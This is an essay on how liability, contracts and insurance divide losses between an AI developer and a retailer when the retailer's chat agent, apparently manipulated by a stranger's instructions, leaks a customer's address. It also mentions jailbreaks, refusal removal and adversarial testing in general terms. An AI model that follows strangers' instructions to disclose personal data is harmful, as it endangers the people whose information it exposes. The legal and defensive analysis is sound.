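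A rented model resembles a component, like a motor in someone else's machine. Under the Third Restatement, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker played a substantial part in building it into the product and that integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the maker of a sound component isn't liable for a badly designed product.

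The developer would therefore argue that every current model sometimes follows instructions from strangers, and that the defect was the retailer's decision to give such a model access to the whole database. This is a good argument in the case of the address leak, but it is much weaker if the developer's engineers helped design the agent, or if its model follows strangers' instructions far more often than its rivals' models do.

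The developer may also argue that it warned the retailer and relied on it to protect customers. Courts have long accepted this defense from drug makers, which usually warn the doctor and not the patient. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court applied a similar rule to an asbestos supplier. A supplier can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the buyer, or by selling to a buyer that knows or should know of the danger, but it must also reasonably rely on that buyer to warn the people who will be exposed.

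A retailer is a poor substitute for a doctor, who has years of training and examines each patient. A developer might reasonably rely on a bank with its own AI security team, but often not on a shop with ten employees. The rule also concerns warnings, so it doesn't excuse a defective design.

If the buyer substantially changes a product in a way the maker could not have foreseen, the maker is usually not liable for harm the change causes. Liability is harder to decide when the maker could have foreseen the change. In 1993 Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old grocery worker, lost his hand and lower forearm in a meat grinder. Its safety guard had been removed while the grinder was in his employer's possession. New York's highest court ruled in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that a maker may have to warn about such a change even when it isn't liable for the design. The jury divided responsibility between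 the two companies, assigning 5% to the grinder's maker, which had given no warning, and 95% to the employer. A developer that knows its customers often turn off a filter is in much the same position as the maker.

### When a deployer becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives most of the duties for high-risk systems to the provider, but a deployer can become the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, this happens if a company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer's chat agent isn't high-risk, but if the retailer used the same general-purpose system to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk hiring tool, even without changing any code.

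*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a similar example. A retailer buys a high-risk tool that ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its staff then use the tool to choose employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews and add analysis of applicants' videos. If the original safety assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification.

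Smaller changes are harder to classify. Schnurr considers it uncertain how to treat the retailer if it uses the tool for all its vacancies, retrains it on last year's applications, or adjusts the scoring through a menu that the vendor provides. He lists added tools and reconfigured filters among the changes that may matter, so a deployer that switches off a safeguard on a high-risk system could take on the provider's duties.

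Schnurr also identifies two situations that the rule handles badly. In a hospital, one vendor's permitted update to a risk score may cause another vendor's alarm system to miss deteriorating patients, although nobody has substantially modified either. And an agent with access to a company's systems may start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it, whereas Article 25 is written for cases where somebody chose the new purpose.

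When a deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that status for the system but must help the new provider. Since the July amendment, this help expressly includes technical documents, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider therefore has an unusually direct duty to tell the new provider about known unfixed flaws.

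The duty has a large exception. It doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, reports that a ban in the terms of service won't keep high-risk uses out of a system's intended purpose if the provider's marketing promotes them. Regulators should read the exception in Article 25 the same way. Otherwise, one sentence in a contract could free a developer from the duty to disclose its model's flaws. Article 25 is among the rules the amendment delayed, so it won't apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

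Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give the provider. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials provisionally agreed in March to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models. The amended paragraph now names suppliers of AI models, including open-source general-purpose ones.

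These agreements may be hard to make. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that a deployer may rent a model through a cloud company, or buy a third company's product built on a model, and have no contract with the developer. The developer may not know that the deployer exists. CERRE describes two ways to pass information along, directly from each supplier or link by link down the chain. Going link by link is more realistic for a warning about a flaw, but if one company fails to forward the warning, everyone below it in the chain is left uninformed.

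A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can also become the provider of the new version. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, far more than a retailer would use to teach a model its returns policy. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model also takes far less computing power than that. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the underlying test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Regulators should apply that test to models whose refusals have been removed, rather than rely on computing power alone.

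### Who pays under the EU liability directive

The AI Act assigns duties, but the new product liability directive governs who must compensate the victim. The Council of the EU's text of the directive has no category for deployers. It makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable, and a manufacturer can be anyone who develops a product for their own use or puts their own name on one. A retailer that builds an agent on a rented model and offers it under its own brand would probably count as a manufacturer. A business that only uses somebody else's finished chatbot might not, though the victim could still sue it for negligence.

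The developer would be liable as the maker of a component if the model was defective and made the agent defective. The woman could then recover her full compensation from either company. The company that paid could seek a contribution from the other under national law.

The developer has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the retailer's instructions. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer too, unless it proves that the harm came from a part it didn't change. Under the directive, warnings don't make a defective product safe, so telling the retailer about the leak would not be enough to free the developer from liability.

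Under the directive, a company that builds a very small firm's software into its product can agree not to recover the cost of a defect from that firm. The victim can still claim against both.

### Blaming the machine, and blaming the supplier

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong advice from the airline's website chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* explains the tribunal's view that a company must take reasonable care to make its website accurate, whether the words come from a fixed page or a chatbot. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves open whether Air Canada could have recovered anything from a supplier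 of the software.

California has since ruled out the airline's argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The retailer could not blame the agent for giving out the address, but it and the developer could still blame each other, and AB 316 doesn't divide the loss between them.

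*Mobley v. Workday* may make a supplier directly liable for work that its customers delegate to it. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's software for screening job applicants discriminated by race, age and disability. The federal court in California rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing applicants to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

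In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants (Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025)). Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law doesn't let applicants sue over a practice that merely has a worse effect on older people, according to HR Dive. In June, the court granted part of Workday's latest motion to dismiss and denied the rest (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026)). FMG Law notes that some disability claims survived on the theory that the software may treat signs such as employment gaps as a stand-in for illness. The June ruling didn't decide whether Workday discriminated.

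The agency theory fits a tool that decides who gets an interview better than it fits a general-purpose model. The retailer's developer, for example, didn't agree to run the retailer's customer service. But more companies may come to resemble Workday as they sell agents that do whole jobs. Employers also can't count on the theory to protect them, because hiring a legal agent doesn't normally release a company from its own duties under discrimination law.

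### The AI LEAD Act

US Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Democratic senator Dick Durbin and Republican senator Josh Hawley, would create federal rules for dividing liability. They introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product, and strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A court would have to dismiss any other deployer from the case if the developer was a party and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the deployer could have to pay instead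 and could then seek reimbursement from the developer.

This is simple and protects small businesses, but, oddly, it can spare a deployer that knew about a flaw. If a shop uses a ready-made agent as the developer intended, knowing that it leaks addresses, the bill would not make the shop liable alongside a solvent developer, because the shop has neither modified nor misused the agent. Victims might still have a state negligence claim, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

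Switching off a safeguard might not count as a substantial modification under the bill. A change counts only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and a developer that supplies an off switch has arguably authorised its use. The retailer in the main example might not benefit from these rules anyway, because it built its own agent and the bill defines a developer as anyone who designs or codes an AI system for its own commercial use.

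The rule for shared fault is also confusing, because each company may be "jointly and severally liable" but only for the portion of harm its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally means each party is liable for all of the harm, so Congress would need to say which rule it wants.

### One $10 million loss, five sets of facts

Suppose testers found the leak before release, a stranger later exploited it, and a court puts the loss at $10 million. The victim did nothing wrong. The splits below illustrate how the tests might apply and are not predictions of what a court would do.

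| What happened | Developer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knew and kept silent | $8 million (80%) | $2 million (20%) |
| The developer warned the retailer and offered a safeguard, which the retailer switched off | $1 million (10%) | $9 million (90%) |
| The retailer found the flaw and the developer declined to fix it | $7 million (70%) | $3 million (30%) |
| The retailer's own tools created the flaw | Nothing | $10 million (100%) |
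| Both knew and neither acted | $5 million (50%) | $5 million (50%) |

If the developer keeps silent about the flaw, it deserves most of the blame, because one email would have let the retailer protect its customers. The retailer still bears some liability, since it gave a model access to every address without checking whether a stranger could use the model to get one. If the flaw were a jailbreak that takes specialists weeks to find, the retailer's share should be close to zero.

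A retailer that switches off a safeguard it was warned to keep is like Liriano's employer. The developer pays slightly more than the grinder's maker did because a developer that hosts its model may be able to see that the retailer has turned off a filter and ask why. The developer's share should be much larger, perhaps 40%, if the warning was one line in a 200-page document or if the filter blocked so many honest customers that no retailer could reasonably leave it on.

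When the developer declines to fix a flaw that the retailer reported, it refuses a repair that only it can make. The retailer pays 30% because it kept address lookup on after learning of the danger. If the developer had no fix, told the retailer so at once and advised it to restrict the database, the retailer should bear most of the loss.

The retailer pays $1 million more here than when the developer kept silent and the retailer did no test. It pays the extra for leaving the lookup on after finding the flaw, not for testing, since it could have avoided the whole loss by turning the lookup off. Courts can narrow the gap by holding a retailer that didn't test liable for what a sensible test would have found.

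Suppose instead that the retailer's programmers wrote a lookup tool that ignores who is logged in. Even a model that followed every instruction would return the wrong person's address. The developer pays nothing because better training would not have prevented the error. That would change if the developer had supplied the faulty code as a sample or had reviewed and approved the design.

If both companies knew about the flaw and neither acted, an equal split is a reasonable starting point. The retailer could have protected its own customers at lower cost than the developer could, but the developer may have been able to protect everyone using the model at lower cost. A court should shift more of the liability to a company that had told the other it would deal with the problem, since the other may have held back for that reason.

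### When one company cannot pay

Under the 70/30 split, the developer owes $7 million and the retailer owes $3 million. If one of them is insolvent and pays nothing, the amount the victim collects depends on the rule for joint liability. The last row assumes that $6 million of her loss is economic and $4 million is not.

| Rule | She collects if the developer is insolvent | She collects if the retailer is insolvent |
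|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | $3 million | $7 million |
| Full joint and several liability | $10 million | $10 million |
| Joint liability only for a company more than 50% at fault | $3 million | $10 million |
| Joint liability only for economic losses | $7.2 million | $8.8 million |

Full joint liability seems fairer when the developer cannot pay, because the retailer, unlike the victim, chose the developer and could have asked about its finances. It is harsh on a retailer that was 30% at fault, which may pay the entire $10 million and be left with a worthless $7 million claim against the developer. But if each company pays only its own share, a victim who was not at fault loses $7 million.

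It works only if the remaining company can pay. A small retailer facing a $10 million bill may go bankrupt too, and the victim would then collect far less than the table shows. The EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, for victims when the liable companies are insolvent.

The table also leaves out the attacker. In some US states, a jury can assign the attacker a share of the fault, which reduces what each company owes where the companies are not jointly liable. Attackers can rarely pay their share, so this can cost the victim more than a company's insolvency would. The EU directive doesn't allow this reduction.

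### Three ways to settle it in advance

Lawmakers could replace these case-by-case judgements with a simpler rule. Under a *developer-pays rule*, liability stays with the developer unless the deployer changes or misuses the system, much as in the AI LEAD Act. Under a *notice rule*, liability passes to the deployer once the developer has given adequate warning. Under a *fix rule*, the developer and deployer share losses until a fix is available, and after that whoever failed to apply it bears the loss.

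Small deployers would do best under the developer-pays rule. A business with ten employees can't retrain a model and may not understand a report about one. But the rule also gives the business little reason to limit what its agent can access, which is often the cheapest protection.

The notice rule would be hardest on small deployers. A developer can send a warning to a thousand shops for almost nothing. If it sent each shop 50 warnings a year and each warning took two hours to assess, the shops would spend 100,000 hours a year on them, mostly repeating one another's work. Some warnings would also never arrive, for the reasons CERRE gives. A legislature that chose this rule would need to define "adequate" notice strictly, requiring each warning to state the affected versions, the measured failure rate and a protective step that the deployer can afford.

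The fix rule works well for small deployers when the developer hosts the model and can install the fix for everyone. A deployer that has to do the work itself needs a reasonable period to finish it. The retailer's rebuild takes two months, so it would be wrong to hold the retailer liable for the whole loss on the day after the developer recommends it.

The developer of an open-weight model can't see who runs it, update their copies or switch them off. A developer-pays rule would make the developer answer for uses it can't control, which might persuade some developers to stop releasing weights. Other developers would be abroad or have no money to pay damages. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could have to pay in place of a developer that a US court can't reach. The EU directive exempts non-commercial open-source software, so only the company that builds the software into a commercial product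 is liable. A developer that releases weights to attract paying customers may not qualify for this exemption.

The notice rule suits open-weight models better than the fix rule does, because the developer can publish warnings beside the download and the deployer controls everything else. The fix rule also works if the developer publishes corrected weights, but a deployer that fine-tuned the old version may have to repeat its training and testing before switching. Neither rule should protect a developer that released a model it knew to be dangerous in ways that no deployer could limit.

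The fix rule works poorly for flaws that nobody can fully fix. Retraining cut the address leak from 3% of conversations to 0.2%. If that counts as a fix and the retailer installs it at once, the rule doesn't specify who pays for the remaining leaks. If it doesn't count, the companies keep sharing losses indefinitely, even if the retailer never restricts the database.

The developer-pays rule would give the developer a lasting reason to push the rate below 0.2%, but it would also make the developer insure customers who give its model far too much access. The notice rule would give the retailer a reason to restrict that access. But once the developer had sent its warning, it would have little legal reason to retrain the model.

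The fix rule still seems the best of the three, with some changes. Victims should be able to collect from either company. A protection in the deployer's system, such as limiting which records the agent can open, should count as a fix even if the model remains flawed. A warning should increase the deployer's share only if it comes with a step the deployer can reasonably take. The companies should share any loss that remains after both have done what they reasonably could, so that each still gains from reducing it.

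The companies would share any losses the address leak caused between the launch on 1 March and the planned end of the rebuild on 30 April. The retailer would bear the larger share if the developer had warned it, because the retailer could have turned off address lookup in an afternoon. If the rebuild was still unfinished in May without a good reason, the retailer would bear any new loss alone.

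## Contracts and insurance for known flaws

A retailer usually accepts a developer's standard terms when it opens an account. Those terms can replace the default division of a loss between the two companies, and they tend to leave the retailer with most of it. The retailer's insurance may not cover that loss.

### The developers' standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's services agreement treat flaws in much the same way:

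| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Service comes "as is", with no promise that it is accurate or free of errors | Service will broadly match its documentation, but no promise to correct defects |
| Liability cap | Fees from the past 12 months | The same, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Developer covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
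| Customer covers | Claims related to data it supplies or to forbidden uses | Claims related to any application it builds on the service |
| Limits on testing | No reverse engineering | No reverse engineering or bypassing of safety measures |
| Notice of known flaws | No promise | No promise |

The OpenAI column describes the May 2025 version of the agreement. A version dated January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

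The two rows on what each side covers describe indemnities, which are promises to pay for outsiders' claims against the other side. Both developers would defend the retailer in a copyright suit, but not in a suit over an address its agent leaked. OpenAI's *Service terms* withdraw even the copyright protection for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

The retailer's promises to the developer go much further. OpenAI's wording would cover the retailer's agent, and Anthropic's arguably covers the addresses in the retailer's database. If the woman in hiding sued the developer, the developer could try to make the retailer pay, and neither company's cap would limit the amount. But Anthropic's customers don't have to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own wilful misconduct or breach of the law.

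OpenAI comes closest to a notice clause when it promises to tell customers about updates that materially reduce what the service can do, but that promise doesn't cover a leak that was there from the start. Anthropic's cap applies even if the company knew in advance that the damage was possible, so the retailer can't recover more than the cap just by proving that Anthropic knew of the flaw. Under OpenAI's contract, the retailer might recover more than the cap by showing that hiding a severe flaw was gross negligence. California law, which governs both companies' contracts with American customers, adds some protection, because the state's supreme court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury.

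OpenAI's ban on bypassing safety measures also affects testing, because a contractor who persuades the agent to do something it would otherwise refuse breaks it. A customer that breaks the ban loses its protection against claims for indirect losses, such as OpenAI's lost profits, so the retailer should get written permission before testing.

### Why the victim can still sue

The woman never agreed to the contract between the retailer and the developer, so its liability cap can't reduce her claim. OpenAI's agreement gives outsiders no rights, which stops her from enforcing its promises but doesn't affect a claim for negligence or a defective product.

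The retailer could try to limit her claim through its terms, which she may have accepted when she ordered. This rarely works for physical injuries. In the United States, the Third Restatement rejects waivers as a defence when a new product injures someone, and the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 doesn't let a business exclude liability to consumers for death or injury from its negligence. But American courts sometimes enforce waivers of liability for ordinary negligence, and an arbitration clause could move her claim out of court.

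### A $3 million loss under a $200,000 cap

Suppose the retailer pays the developer $200,000 a year. The woman wins $3 million and collects all of it from the retailer, and the court puts the developer's share at 70%, or $2.1 million.

| Contract | Developer reimburses | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Cap at the past 12 months' fees | $200,000 | $2.8 million |
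| Same cap, three months after the first payment | $50,000 | $2.95 million |
| Cap at ten times annual fees | $2 million | $1 million |

The developer might owe even less, because both standard agreements exclude indirect losses and a court may treat the retailer's payment to a third party as an indirect loss.

Developers have a serious reason for these caps, because one flaw can hit many customers at once. If the same flaw hit 1,000 such customers, who together pay $200 million in annual fees, the developer would owe $2.1 billion without the cap and at most $200 million with it. This reason is much weaker when the developer knew of the flaw and kept silent, since a warning would have let its customers limit their losses.

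### What a deployer should ask for

| Clause | Why a developer may resist | A reasonable compromise |
|---|---|---|
| List of known flaws at handover | The list could leak, and claimants could use it in court | Severe flaws only, with effects and rates but no attacks |
| Notice of new flaws within a fixed time | Many reports turn out to be wrong | The clock starts when the developer confirms the flaw |
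| Period for fixing | Some flaws have no complete fix | A fix, or a statement of the remaining failure rate |
| Right to test | Tests look like attacks and could help someone copy the model | Registered accounts and agreed limits |
| Right to suspend use | Customers could use it to escape a minimum payment | Only while a severe flaw remains unfixed |
| Indemnity for undisclosed flaws | One flaw could bring claims from thousands of customers | A separate, higher cap |

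In return, the deployer should accept a duty to apply fixes, provided it has time to check that they don't break its product. A short clause could read:

> A severe flaw is one that could expose personal data, cause an unauthorised action or lead to injury. The developer must list all confirmed severe flaws at handover and report each new one within seven days of confirming it. A credible report counts as confirmed after 14 days unless the developer has refuted it. Each notice must state the effect, the affected versions, the measured failure rate and a protective step. Within 30 days of the notice, the developer must supply a fix or state the failure rate that remains. The deployer must take each protective step and apply each fix within 14 days, or give a written reason and a later date. The deployer may test its product from registered accounts, and may suspend use without charge while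 a severe flaw remains unfixed. If the developer fails to report a severe flaw on time, it must cover any resulting third-party claims, up to ten times the annual fees.

The 14-day limit on unconfirmed reports matters because a developer could otherwise avoid giving notice by never investigating.

At OpenAI, a customer's order form overrides the standard agreement, so a clause about known flaws should go in the order form. Anthropic can update its standard terms on 30 days' notice, so a customer should get the clause in a signed amendment that later updates can't change.

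A retailer that spends $200,000 a year may get little of this from a leading developer. It should press hardest for notice of flaws, which is easy for the developer to give and lets the retailer protect its customers. But once the retailer knows about a flaw, it may bear more of any later loss and may have to tell its insurer.

### How insurers treat a flaw the company already knew about

The standard American general liability policy doesn't cover injuries that a company knew about before the policy began, but it may cover injuries from a known flaw that hadn't yet hurt anyone. If the retailer learned of the leak in February and bought such a policy in March, the policy could still cover an attack on a customer in April.

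Professional and cyber policies are usually stricter. Many exclude claims arising from circumstances the company knew about beforehand and could have expected to lead to a claim. An insurer that wanted to refuse payment could use the retailer's signed risk acceptance as strong evidence. If the retailer already has such a policy when the contractor reports the leak, it should check whether it can notify the insurer immediately, because many policies then treat a later claim as belonging to the policy year in which notice was given.

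If a retailer hides the leak when it applies for insurance, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy from the start. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, over its statements about using multi-factor authentication. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A retailer that discloses the leak may have to pay more, accept an exclusion for that flaw or promise to finish the rebuild by 30 April, but it will know what its policy covers.

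Knowledge of a flaw may also affect the insurance that protects directors personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this cover over a safety issue that staff had reported internally, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Sacks thought the risk of losing cover could strengthen a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls. But that risk could also discourage staff from reporting problems.

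### AI exclusions since 2025

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover harms it causes. Insurers call this silent cover, and the broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. In 2025, Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. It applies to AI use "by any person or entity", as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, so an insurer might invoke it even when only the attacker used AI. The exclusion also covers a company's own AI policies and procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

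The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which can include violations of privacy. The retailer would lose any cover for both the leak and the attack.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so cover for the attack might survive.
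- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate form of cover for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. National Law Review notes that such broad definitions may be ambiguous, and courts read ambiguity against the insurer. That rule could help a company whose software only predicts the next word in a form, but not a retailer whose AI agent writes replies to customers.

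It is unclear how many insurers use the exclusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers filed, but approval only allows an insurer to use a form. The head of Testudo, which sells AI cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the standard exclusions immediately. In July 2026, an executive who helped write them told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions and says it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them.

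Even a dedicated AI insurance policy may not cover the flaw that matters most to the retailer. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, because three developers hold over 80% of the enterprise market and one defect could produce claims from many customers at once. Developers cap their liability for the same reason. If both protect themselves, the retailer has neither insurance nor a useful contract claim for a flaw it can't repair. The exclusion would also cause disputes in cases like the address leak, which involves both a model failure and a customer's configuration error. Trout and colleagues concede that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell the two apart.

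### Policies that depend on tests

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models. From January 2027, Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy for agents that exceed their authority or expose data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy can also cover bodily injury claims, so it fits the retailer better than most.

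Other policies require adversarial testing. The voice company ElevenLabs obtained the first policy based on AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The certification involves more than 5,000 adversarial simulations, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC first helps a company close gaps in its protections and then attacks the system, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The last step is an independent audit of the evidence. To be certified, a system must reach set scores in the quarterly tests that AIUC-1 requires.

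Five thousand simulations may still miss a rare flaw. If the testers divided them evenly among the six areas the certification assesses, each area would get about 830. An agent that leaks in 0.2% of attempts would have about a 19% chance of getting through 830 independent attempts without a leak. The retailer should therefore ask how many attempts targeted its own worst harm.

### Could insurers enforce testing standards?

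Insurers have a financial reason to demand good tests, since they pay when a system fails. They can refuse cover, charge more for weak safeguards or reject claims from customers that broke the policy's conditions. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the fire risks of electrical equipment. Its standards later became part of building codes. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that AI insurers should require practices such as adversarial testing, much as cyber insurers require security measures.

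Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example than it first appears. *Operational Agency* (2026) also expresses hope that insurers will act as private regulators, but it cites research showing that cyber insurers struggled to work out which controls reduce risk, despite using increasingly detailed questionnaires. Test scores should predict claims better than questionnaire answers do, but insurers can check this only against actual claims, and the models may change before enough claims arrive.

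Competition is a bigger obstacle. If a test costs $30,000 and takes $10,000 off the premium, the discount alone won't persuade a retailer to test. The insurer would have to make the test a condition of cover, and a rival could then win the customer by not requiring one. Testudo already advertised its policy as free of invasive audits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other failures that critics have documented, including insurers that underpriced risks to gain customers or encouraged customers to hide information.

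Insurers also have little influence over the largest developers, whose potential liabilities far exceed the cover available. Trout proposes that lawmakers require these developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. With only a few customers and no competitors, a mutual could inspect each developer closely. Trout and colleagues say that nuclear insurers, which invested in engineers and on-site inspections, rated accident risks accurately by the 1970s despite having very little data. Trout works for AIUC, which stands to gain from more AI insurance, though he says the company did not fund his research. His proposal seems sensible for catastrophes, but it would do nothing about a shop's address leak. For ordinary deployers, a legal minimum for testing would work better than letting each insurer set its own, because no insurer could then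 win customers by requiring less testing.

Refusing claims is an insurer's strongest way to enforce a standard, but it can leave victims without compensation. If a retailer skips a quarterly test and its insurer won't pay, the person harmed may collect almost nothing from a bankrupt business. Compulsory car insurance in the UK largely avoids this problem because the insurer generally has to pay the injured person even when the driver broke the policy's terms. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the driver. Any law that requires AI insurance should include the same rule.
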